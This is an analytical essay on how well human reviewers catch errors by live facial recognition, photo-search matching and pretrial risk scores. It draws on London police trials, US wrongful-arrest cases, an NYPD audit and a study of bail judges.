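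The watchlists contained between 306 and 2,401 people. The system scored passers-by's faces from 0 to 1 for similarity to people on the list. When a score reached 0.55, it sent an alert to a control room, usually in a van. Officers there compared the two pictures and had to decide whether the match was more likely than not to be right. If they thought so, they radioed a description to colleagues, who looked for the person and checked their identity.

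Fussey and Murray analyzed 42 alerts, leaving out one repeat and three that came before the street teams were ready. Officers rejected 16 of the matches and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them, mostly in crowds. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one. If the officers had judged well whether each match was more likely right than wrong, more than half of these stops should have found the right person, but only 36 percent did.

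Officers caught at most 53 percent of the wrong matches, or 16 of 30. That figure assumes that all 16 matches they rejected were wrong and that the four people lost in the crowd were correctly matched. If those four were also wrong matches, officers caught 16 of 34, or 47 percent. Any rejected match that was correct would lower the rate further. The exact rate is unknown because nobody checked the identities of the people whose matches officers rejected.

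Review still reduced the number of errors. If officers had stopped everyone they could find, and the rejected matches were all wrong, 30 of 38 stops (79 percent) would have been mistakes. With review, 14 of 22 were (64 percent). But the software was wrong so often that even someone rejecting matches at random would have reduced errors. By the condition set out earlier, when 30 of 42 alerts are wrong, a reviewer needs a catch rate only about 0.4 times their false rejection rate to do so.

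The officers became more willing to reject matches as the trials went on. They accepted the first seven, six of which were wrong, and first rejected one midway through the third trial. Over the remaining 35 alerts, they rejected 16 and stopped eight people who had been wrongly matched, so the share of wrong matches they caught rose from zero to at most two-thirds. At the first trial's briefing, an officer had described the technology as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Fussey and Murray heard less of this overconfidence later, and saw the reviewers become more confident in their own judgment. The cameras, watchlists and locations also changed, so experience may not account for all of the improvement.

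Several of the rejected matches were obvious mistakes. The reasons in the trial records include a passer-by of the wrong gender, people of different ethnicities, and a watchlist photograph of someone older than the passer-by. Close lookalikes were harder to judge, as the passport experiments would suggest. A visible difference could also mislead officers. In Soho, officers in the van were starting to conclude from an apparent age gap that a match was wrong, but a colleague had already stopped the person. The match was correct, and it was the only one confirmed that day.

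Officers also tended to stop people when they were unsure about a match. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". Control room staff sometimes radioed a description while they were still discussing the match, to avoid losing the person, and officers tried to make the stop every time. In the last trial, the officers in the van adopted a policy of stopping the person if they disagreed about a match.

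During that trial, officers in the street also received alerts on handheld devices, partly as an extra check, since they could compare the picture with the person in front of them. They never rejected a match that the control room had accepted. On at least five occasions they decided themselves to stop someone, and three of those five people were the wrong person. According to Fussey and Murray, the control room had already discarded all three of those matches, although the log for one suggests that it was too busy to respond. The control room had also rejected one of the two correct matches. The extra check therefore recovered one correct match, but it also led to as many as three mistaken stops that the control room would have prevented.

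Comparing faces can't reveal mistakes in the watchlist itself. In Romford, the system correctly identified someone who was still on the watchlist but no longer wanted, because the courts had already dealt with the case. Officers stopped the person needlessly and then took no action, but the reviewers considered the match correct.

The definition of a false alert can also hide reviewers' errors. In a study of similar trials by South Wales Police, the evaluators called an alert false if the human operators judged it to be wrong. Under that definition, the London system would have produced 16 false alerts, and the 14 wrong matches that officers accepted would count as correct. Evaluators need to check people's identities to measure how accurate the reviewers are.

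### What changed by 2025

The Metropolitan Police reported that its cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of which the force counted as false. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers did not stop four of those 10 people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them.

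| | Six trials, 2018–19 | September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 42 | 2,077 |
| Wrong alerts | At least 14, at most 34 | 10 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of all alerts | 33% to 81% | 0.5% |
| People stopped because of a wrong alert | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong alerts with no stop | At most 20 | 4 |

Almost all of this improvement happened before an officer looked at an alert. If officers had accepted every alert in the later period, they would have stopped 10 wrong people in a year instead of six. If they had accepted every alert in the trials, they would have stopped about 30 wrong people in six days.

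One reason is that the force now requires a higher similarity score. According to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the threshold was 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024, then 0.62 for about two weeks in July, and has been 0.64 since 25 July 2024. From January to early September 2024, 2.1 percent of alerts were false, or one for every 33,435 faces. None of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year was false. South West Londoner, a local news outlet, reports that 87.5 percent of alerts in 2020 were false, though the force used the system only three times that year.

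Trial records show that a higher threshold can prevent wrong stops but also remove correct matches. Fussey and Murray list similarity scores for nine of the 14 wrong matches that led to stops, and all nine were 0.60 or lower. A threshold of 0.64 would have prevented all nine, which the officers failed to catch, but it would also have removed five of the eight correct matches. The force has since changed its software, so a score of 0.64 may not mean the same thing today. Any increase in the threshold still makes the system miss more wanted people, and false-alert figures don't include these misses because a missed person triggers no alert.

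It is much less clear what the officers at the screen contributed. They caught at most 40 percent of the false matches, and only if they rejected all four that did not lead to a stop. The force's announcement does not explain why officers did not stop those four people. They may have seen that the matches were wrong, or they may have failed to find the people in time, as happened in the trials. The judges' figures cover a slightly different period, from January to 10 October 2025. There were 12 false alerts in that period, and officers approached nobody in four of them, which lowers the maximum to one-third. With so few cases, neither figure is a good guide to how well officers would do over several years.

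Software this accurate is hard to improve on. If stopping the wrong person is as bad as letting a wanted one go, officers who reject four wrong matches do more good than harm only if they reject fewer than four of the 2,067 right ones. Officers may also find it hard to stay alert. In laboratory research cited by White and colleagues, people were worse at detecting mismatches when only one pair in ten was a mismatch. In London, about one alert in 200 is now wrong.

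The force's current policy, which Holgate and Farbey quote, forbids treating a stop as the automatic result of an alert. But it also states a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person, subject to their review of the match and an assessment of risk. So officers aren't required to reject every match they doubt, and may approach the person anyway. This makes some sense if the stop is short and the person may be wanted for rape, because letting the right person go could be much worse than briefly questioning the wrong one.

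Eight of the 10 people in the false alerts were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had tested the software on footage from real deployments and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. Ten cases are too few to show whether the system now makes more mistakes about Black people in the street. Where the police put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist can also affect who gets stopped in error.

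Results from other forces show how much the reviewer's job depends on who walks past the cameras. The campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that a British Transport Police pilot scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. The false-alert rate per face was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but nearly all of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were right. An officer who had learned from the Metropolitan Police's results to trust alerts would have been misled in the stations. Greater Manchester Police reported that live facial recognition led officers to approach people 57 times in the last three months of 2025 and to make 30 arrests, none of them after a false alert.

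### The check in the street

The identity check corrected the mistakes that officers at the screen had missed. It exposed all 14 wrong matches among the people stopped in the trials, and in the later period none of the six mistaken stops led to an arrest. The checks worked because they used evidence that doesn't depend on how similar two faces look. People in the trials usually showed an identity document, and when they didn't, officers could use a mobile fingerprint scanner.

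Simply looking at the person is less reliable. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues had Australian passport officers compare photographs on identity cards with the people carrying them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the cards that showed someone else. The comparison may well be harder when a camera has picked out a lookalike from a watchlist of more than 10,000 people, as in London today.

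A quick identity check can make a wrong match far less harmful, but an innocent passer-by has to convince the police of who they are, perhaps in front of colleagues or neighbors. In the trials, if someone refused to give fingerprints in the street, officers could arrest them and take them to a police station for more checks.

The number of people who bear this burden depends on which stops are counted. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, reports that in 2025 the police stopped 925 people after alerts and took no further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly and wants the force to stop using the technology. Most of the 925 stops can't have resulted from false alerts, since the force counted only 12 that year. The watchlists include people who must obey court orders, and officers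 may stop them just to check compliance. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. More accurate human review would not have prevented the other 27 stops, because the software had apparently found the right people.

Shaun Thompson's case shows how a stop can go wrong even when officers suspect that the match is mistaken. Thompson, who is Black, volunteers with a group that tries to keep young Londoners away from violence. On 23 February 2024 he passed police cameras near London Bridge, and the software matched him with his brother. The brother was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

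A brother is about as difficult a lookalike as a reviewer could face, yet the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist. They still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers let him go after he showed them his passport photograph on his phone and they looked up his brother's police record. South West Londoner reports that this took 30 minutes and Thompson had shown several identity documents.

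The officers correctly suspected an error in a very hard comparison, but they still required Thompson to prove that the software was wrong. An experiment that measured only whether they believed the match would have counted this as a success. For such doubts to protect people, officers need clear permission to act on them by ending the encounter, or at least by accepting ordinary proof of identity without threatening arrest.

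Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the force to court. In December 2024 the police agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and the claimants withdrew the part of the case about his stop. They continued to challenge the policy the force had adopted that September, arguing that it left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras.

The High Court rejected that challenge on 21 April 2026. Holgate and Farbey found that the policy set clear enough limits on why and where the police could use the system and whom they could look for, so its use was "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The claimants had not asked the court to decide whether the policy was proportionate. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges were not concerned with the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool.

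The judges described how trained officers review each alert before acting and recorded the number of false alerts, but they did not assess how many wrong matches the officers catch. They also did not have to decide whether the officers at London Bridge should have let Thompson go as soon as they doubted the match. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, nevertheless treated the ruling as support for the safeguards in practice. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, he stressed that "every alert is reviewed by trained officers before any action is taken".

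## Does calling a match "only a lead" prevent wrongful arrests?

Someone whom live facial recognition has mistaken for a wanted person can often correct the mistake within minutes by showing a passport. But police may run a photo search months after the crime, and the person it points to may hear nothing until officers arrive with a warrant. The rule that a match is only a lead therefore has to protect that person before the arrest. New York Police Department (NYPD) policy calls a match "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest", as quoted in *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Probable cause means the reasonable grounds for suspicion that American law requires for an arrest.

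Calling a match "only a lead" has not kept every innocent person out of jail. In June 2026, the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* reported that 15 people in the United States were known to have been wrongfully arrested after a match. Nobody has counted the people the rule has protected.

### From a picture to an arrest

Several people may check a wrong match before it leads to an arrest, though police don't carry out every check in every case.

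| Step | Who could catch the error | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting the picture | Detective or analyst | How blurred, dark or angled the face is |
| Choosing from the candidate list | Analyst or detective | The picture and a set of lookalikes |
| Investigating the candidate | Detective | Both faces, and any other evidence the detective looks for |
| Photo lineup | Witness | A handful of photographs, to compare with a memory |
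| Warrant | Judge | What the detective put in the application |
| Arrest | Arresting officers | The warrant and the person it names |

The software can return lookalikes even for a bad picture, so whoever submits pictures needs to discard unusable ones. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a search with a grainy, badly lit picture of a man who wasn't looking at the camera, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his lawsuit. In New York, investigators reportedly submitted photographs of celebrities as stand-ins for suspects, which department policy forbids. The software then finds people who look like the celebrity, and a detective who receives only a name can't tell that the search used a stand-in.

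Whoever picks a face from the candidate list doesn't know whether the right person is on it. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and a detective ran a search with a still from the bank's camera. The search returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a different man's Facebook profile, according to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026). The detective chose Osorio, and Osorio's lawsuit doesn't explain why.

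Of everyone who handles a match, the detective has the best chance of catching an error. A detective can find out where the candidate lives, how tall they are and where their phone was on the day of the crime, none of which depends on how similar two faces look. But these checks can only prevent a wrongful arrest if the detective makes them and waits for the results. According to Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

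The judge who signs the warrant depends on what the detective chose to include in the application. In a case about a 2024 killing in Cleveland, the ACLU of Ohio argues that police improperly hid their use of facial recognition when they applied for a search warrant. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how a facial recognition search can be left out of the official account of a case, which then starts with the police already having a suspect. A judge who reads such an account has no reason to ask how reliable the facial recognition search was.

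An identity check protects people who are misidentified in the street, but it doesn't protect someone wrongly identified through a photo search by the time of the arrest. The warrant already names the wrong person, so their identity document only confirms that they are the person officers came to arrest.

The people in the chain may also work for different agencies. A detective in Fargo, North Dakota, used another agency's match to get a nationwide warrant for Angela Lipps, a woman in Tennessee, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026). US Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She is suing for $10 million, and the Fargo police deny that they broke the law.

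### Why a witness repeats the software's mistake

A photo lineup shows a witness the suspect's picture among several "fillers", people the police know did not commit the crime. The fillers are there to expose guessing. A witness with a poor memory who picks somebody anyway will usually pick a filler, and the police then know not to rely on that witness.

This protection depends on the police having found their suspect through something other than looks, such as a tip or a fingerprint. An innocent suspect then has no particular reason to resemble the culprit more than the fillers do. A photo search removes that protection because the software picks the suspect from a whole database for looking like the culprit. The fillers probably look less like the culprit, so an innocent suspect stands out. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken eyewitnesses, told the *Washington Post* that victims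 who see such pictures are very likely to identify someone, even if the identification is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness picks the culprit 60 percent of the time when he is among six photographs, and picks somebody 60 percent of the time when he isn't. If an innocent suspect is there because of a bad tip, the wrong picks spread evenly over six faces, so the witness picks him about 10 percent of the time. The witness is then six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, and a detective who was 50 percent sure of the suspect's guilt before the lineup can be 86 percent sure after the witness picks him. But if software chose the innocent suspect because he looks like the culprit, the witness might pick him 50 percent of the time. The detective can then be only 55 percent sure after a pick, barely more than before the lineup.

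The witness may sound equally certain in both cases, because the lookalike does fit the witness's memory. A common precaution against hints is to have an officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect run the lineup. That wouldn't help here, because the bias is already in the choice of photographs.

Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after a tainted lineup, half of the 14 American cases they knew of. Detroit police arrested one of the 14, Porcha Woodruff, in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. In a brief filed in Woodruff's lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a search result is "inherently suggestive". That seems right when the witness remembers only the face. A witness who also remembers something the photographs don't show, such as a limp or a tattooed arm, could still catch the error if the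 police asked about it.

### How many departments skip the other evidence

In January 2025 the *Washington Post* published an investigation into whether police look for other evidence before they arrest someone identified by facial recognition. According to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, the *Post* identified 75 departments that use the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 of the 40 lacked the detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. The other 23 included 15 departments, in 12 states, that had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

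Almost two-thirds of the departments with usable records had broken the rule at least once. Among all 40 that shared records, the figure is between 38 percent, if none of the 17 with thin records had broken it, and 80 percent, if all of them had. The 35 departments that shared nothing could be better or worse, though a department with embarrassing records has an obvious reason to withhold them.

These figures count departments, not arrests, so a department that made one in a hundred of its arrests this way counts the same as one that made all of them this way. Many of the people arrested may also have been guilty. The investigation is strong evidence that officers in many places treat a match as enough for an arrest, but it doesn't show how often that led them to arrest the wrong person.

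The *Post* also examined the eight wrongful arrests then known. In every one, police had skipped at least one basic step, such as checking an alibi. This alone would prove little, since an arrest is more likely to be wrong if nobody checked. The departments' records are stronger evidence because the reporters didn't select them for their bad outcomes.

Biometric Update, a trade news site, concludes that the police are at fault, not the software, much as Detroit's police chief did after Robert Williams's arrest. Officers could have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests with a phone call or two. But the same article says that the software may work too well, because it finds people who look very much like the suspect. Officers are more likely to skip a check when the person they have found already looks right, and a department that buys the software can expect this.

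### Kimberlee Williams and Robert Dillon

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone went into bank branches in three Maryland counties, impersonated account holders and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture from the security footage to Crimedex, a national email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a photo search and replied with the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

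The investigator told the Montgomery County police that facial recognition had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. He or she told police in the other two counties even less, writing that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in Montgomery County. A detective could easily have taken this for two pieces of evidence, a recognition and another force's investigation, when both came from one search by a stranger on an email list.

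According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives did not try to find out whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although her social media posts from the time were tagged in Oklahoma. Nobody followed up on the fact that one of the fraudulent checks was made out to a name unconnected to the bank accounts. The detectives compared the two faces themselves, thought they looked similar and applied for warrants without telling the court about the search.

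In June 2021 Williams went along on one of her daughters' food deliveries to a military base in Oklahoma, where guards ran a routine identity check and found the warrants. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties. When the last charges were dropped in December, the jail released her onto the street, halfway across the country from home, with no phone and no money. Her lawyers wrote this account to press the Maryland police for changes. But the distance between Oklahoma and Maryland isn't in dispute, and a detective could have asked about it on the first day.

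Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. A sergeant in the sheriff's office allegedly ran the facial recognition search, and Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) reports a 93 percent match with Robert Dillon. That score measures how similar the software found the two faces, not the probability that Dillon was the man, and a close lookalike could also score highly.

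Dillon lived five hours away in Fort Myers and told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, according to the ACLU of Florida, which is representing him in a lawsuit. Police had also searched data from license plate readers, cameras that log passing cars, and found no sign of his vehicles near the restaurant. He could have come in someone else's car, so this didn't clear him, but it was independent evidence that he wasn't there.

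The officer who applied for the warrant left all of this out, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). The application also didn't mention that the picture was of poor quality, that Dillon's distinctive features differed from the suspect's, or that someone from Fort Myers was unlikely to be a "regular" at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. Police arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife, and he spent a night in jail. No court has ruled on these allegations.

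If they are true, the rule failed differently in Florida than in Maryland. The Maryland detectives never looked for independent evidence, whereas the Florida officer had some and went ahead anyway. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes the match as the key evidence police used against Dillon's alibi. Police were supposed to use the alibi to test the match, but they seem to have used the match to test the alibi. An instruction to investigate further would have helped Kimberlee Williams, but it would have helped Dillon only if the police had been willing to change their minds.

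Dillon's isn't the only such case in the area. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) says that Jacksonville police treated candidate matches as probable cause when they should have investigated them.

### What cleared people

| Person arrested | Force that wanted the arrest | Warning sign | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Detroit | Grainy, badly lit picture | Overnight |
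| Trevis Williams | New York | Suspect eight inches shorter | Two days |
| Alvi Choudhury | Thames Valley, England | Home over 100 miles from the crime | Almost 10 hours |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo | Home in Tennessee | At least 108 days |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach | Home five hours away, no trace of his car | One night |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland forces | Home in Oklahoma | Six months |

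*The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) recounts that Robert Williams spent a night in custody before police showed him two images from the shop's security footage, and that he told them he wasn't the man.

In April 2025, New York police looking for a man of about 5 feet 6 arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2, for indecent exposure. His lawyer said prosecutors continued the case even after the defense told them it had evidence that Williams was nowhere near the scene (quoted in The Chief, *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*). The case ended in July, after phone data indicated that he had been elsewhere (Particle News, *City Watchdog Urged to Probe NYPD Facial Recognition After Wrongful Arrest*).

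National guidance in England and Wales, like the American policies, treats matches as "investigative leads only". Alvi Choudhury lives in Southampton, on England's south coast. Thames Valley Police matched him with a burglar in Milton Keynes and asked Hampshire Police to arrest him. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the police database held a photograph of him, more than four years old, only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. The officers who came to interview Choudhury quickly agreed that he was not the burglar in the picture.

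Where the reason for release is known, people were released because of evidence of where they had been or how they looked in person. The rule tells police to check both before an arrest. Checking took the officers who interviewed Choudhury a few moments, but by then he had spent most of a day in custody.

The known cases probably make the errors look easier to catch than they are. Someone who was in Oklahoma during a fraud in Maryland, or who is eight inches taller than the suspect, can prove the mistake and is likely to make the news. An innocent person of the right height who lives two streets from the crime and spent that evening alone might never be able to prove their innocence. Any such people would be missing from every list of wrongful arrests, and checking their alibis and appearance might not have prevented their arrests.

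### When officers say they looked for themselves

The police sometimes reply that an officer personally compared the two pictures instead of just accepting the match. This could well be true. The Maryland detectives did compare the photographs, and somebody at Thames Valley Police reviewed the match to Choudhury.

Having an officer compare the same two photographs again responds to the charge of rubber-stamping, but it adds no independent evidence. The passport officers' scores suggest that even people who compare faces daily are bad at it. The officer also knows that a computer chose this face, so automation bias may make them more likely to accept the match.

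Reviewers can also be careless. Gould thinks the officers who reviewed Choudhury's match saw only that he and the suspect both looked Asian, and missed clear differences. In Kentucky, Osorio alleges in his lawsuit that he and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. If they are right, a careful look would have been enough to rule out both matches, and training or a second reviewer might have helped. Kimberlee Williams may really have resembled the suspect in her case, and a more careful look at the same pictures might then only have made the detectives more confident.

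The software may also send reviewers more wrong candidates from some groups than from others. In test results that the British government published in December 2025, which Gould cites, the false positive rate in photo searches was 5.3 percent for Asian men and zero for white men. It was 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 percent for those aged 41 to 76. Choudhury belongs to both high-rate groups. Even an officer who checked everyone's matches equally carefully would let through more wrong matches of young Asian men, because the software would produce more of them.

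Officers doing a visual check probably discard many candidates who obviously don't look like the suspect, and that prevents some wrongful arrests. But it is a mistake to count the check as corroboration for the candidates who are left, because they are the ones who look most like the suspect.

### What the New York audit counted

Wrongful arrests can't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because caught errors seldom leave a record. A detective who finds that a candidate was in prison on the day of the crime may cross off the name and move on. Before Choudhury's case became public, the association that represents England's elected police commissioners said there was no evidence that bias in the national search tool had harmed anyone, but it attributed this more to luck than to design.

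An audit of searches could in principle fill the gap. On 17 November 2026 the inspector general for the NYPD, part of the city's Department of Investigation, published a report on the force's use of facial recognition. The NYPD's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) puts the number of unreviewed searches at 8,700. The inspector general found that the force largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology, but found weaknesses in its facial recognition policies and procedures and made 17 recommendations. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report.

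This count of searches is the best denominator available for an American force, but calculating a catch rate also requires knowing how many searches produced a wrong candidate and how many of those candidates a supervisor or detective rejected. The published figures show that an internal check can be missing in thousands of cases a year at the country's largest police force. They can't show that the missing reviews did harm, because a supervisor looking at the same pictures might have approved most of the wrong candidates anyway.

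The 26,000 searches and the known wrongful arrests are a poor basis for estimating an error rate. The Legal Aid Society, which defends New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the past five years. If the division had run 26,000 searches in each of those years, that would be about one wrongful arrest per 19,000 searches. But Legal Aid sees only some defendants, many searches never lead to an arrest, and the seven cases may not have come from that division.

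Some searches may also be missing from the count. The Legal Aid Society (2025) pointed out in a letter to the inspector general that NYPD policy restricts comparisons with photographs outside the force's own collection, unless a senior official approves one in a specific case. Legal Aid alleges that a unit in the Intelligence Division avoids the required paperwork and gets other agencies, including the fire department, to run searches for it. NYPD officials told Gothamist that the force never uses a match as the sole cause for an arrest (*Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition*). The NYPD's current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes the technology as something to combine with human analysis and further investigation. An auditor could test the officials' claim by drawing a random sample of arrests that followed a search and checking what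 else was in each file before the arrest.

Supervisors reviewed about two-thirds of the searches, so auditors could compare how often reviewed and unreviewed searches led to the arrest of someone whom the police or a court later cleared. The groups may differ in other ways, since urgent cases might be more likely to skip review, but the comparison would still be better evidence of what supervisors catch than a collection of individual cases.

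### The Kentucky ruling

By the end of 2024, seven American states had barred arrests based on a match alone, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). Elsewhere the rule was mostly department policy, so an officer who ignored it mainly risked an internal reprimand, unless a court held that the arrest also broke the law.

Prosecutors dropped the fraud charges against Osorio in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued the Florence detective. On 6 November 2026 Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled in that lawsuit that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Meredith also refused, for now, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects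 officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

Florence police already had a policy that a match can generate leads but can't establish a suspect's identity on its own, according to Osorio's complaint. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) likewise says that the matching process does not by itself establish probable cause. The ruling means that a detective who arrests someone on a match alone may have to defend the arrest in court and pay damages. That gives officers a personal reason to look for other evidence first, which a policy manual may not.

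The decision came early in the case. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Meredith has not found that the detective skipped the checks. Other federal judges don't have to follow the ruling.

Calling a match "only a lead" also leaves open what counts as corroboration. Police could argue that an officer's own comparison of the faces is enough, or a witness's choice from a lineup. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams and an Indiana law bar warrants that rest only on a match and a lineup. In Florence, the bank teller had seen the man with the fake check in person, and if Osorio looked as different as the lawsuit says, a lineup might have cleared him. But the teller might well have picked a closer lookalike, and the detective could then have told a judge that the match was corroborated.

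## Are judges right when they overrule a risk score?

Judges rarely find out that they jailed someone needlessly before trial, whereas a wrong face match may come to light when the suspect proves to have been in another state. *Who decides?*, a Minneapolis Fed article about bail and algorithms, describes the case of Keith White, who could not pay the $7,500 bail a judge had set and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial. Because he was in jail, court records can't show whether he would have come to his hearings if released.

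Court records show whether defendants missed a hearing or were arrested again only if a judge released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision selects which people have recorded outcomes ("labels"). The records can reveal a mistake when a judge overrules a score to release someone, but not when a judge overrules one to jail someone who would have behaved. Anyone who counted only the recorded mistakes would therefore conclude that overrides to jail people are never wrong.

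Guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released doesn't help much. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the share of bail judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from zero to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of those defendants would have got into trouble.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Judges in that city, a large one in the mid-Atlantic region, worked in shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant faced. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate the missing outcomes in 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for recorded facts such as age at first arrest and previous convictions, then converts the totals into scores from 1 to 6. It recommended jail for the roughly 16 percent of defendants with the highest score for new arrests, and release for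 everyone else. Judges rejected 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, an overall override rate of 18 percent.

Some judges override a tool because they are more lenient than its designers, not because they disagree about who is risky. To separate the two reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 830 of 1,000 defendants. The algorithm would release the 830 with the lowest risk scores. Suppose the judge jails 100 of those 830 and releases 100 people with higher scores instead. If 10 of the people jailed would have committed misconduct, and 30 of the people released in their place do, the judge's choices lead to 20 more cases than the algorithm's. That raises the misconduct rate among the 830 people released by 2.4 percentage points.

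Nobody can observe the 10 in this example. To estimate it, Angelova and colleagues took all defendants below a given score and plotted each judge as a point, with the share of those defendants the judge released on one axis and the misconduct rate among those released on the other. Judges saw similar mixes of defendants, and some released nearly all the low scorers, so a line through the points can be extended to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's height there is an estimate of the misconduct rate if the whole group had been released, including the people who went to jail. Repeating this for different scores gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

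On average, the misconduct rate among defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's, the same gap as in the invented example. That comes to about 300 extra cases of misconduct a year, counting missed court dates and new arrests. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. They include most of the 69 percent who would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random.

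The share of judges who did worse than chance is much less certain than the share who did worse than the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40 percent or close to 100. The estimate that 90 percent did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points, and it barely changed when Angelova and colleagues counted only new arrests, only violent ones or only missed hearings.

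The tool that outperformed the judges wasn't an especially good predictor either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, point out that most risk tools in use are old-fashioned statistical scoring systems, not machine learning. They cite an earlier review of six pretrial tools, which found that when comparing a defendant who got into trouble with one who didn't, such a tool gives the higher score to the one who did 64 to 73 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 50 percent. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's tool with a more sophisticated model using the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95 percent.

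The economists' case for restricting discretion depends on some judges being reliably better than others, and Angelova and colleagues found that some were. They split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose misconduct rate looked one point worse than the algorithm's in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half. But most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show how good a particular judge was, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the tool could not be sure who they were.

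### What the better judges attended to

To see what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups by how likely each was to have done worse than the algorithm. Both groups overrode it about equally often, and for defendants who looked alike on the facts in the tool, but they differed in how they used information that wasn't in the tool.

Judges in that city usually decided before the hearing, using a written report that contained the scores and facts the scores left out. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though such factors do predict misconduct.

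The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate didn't change. The extra detentions mostly fell on people the algorithm considered low-risk, and misconduct among those released did not noticeably decline.

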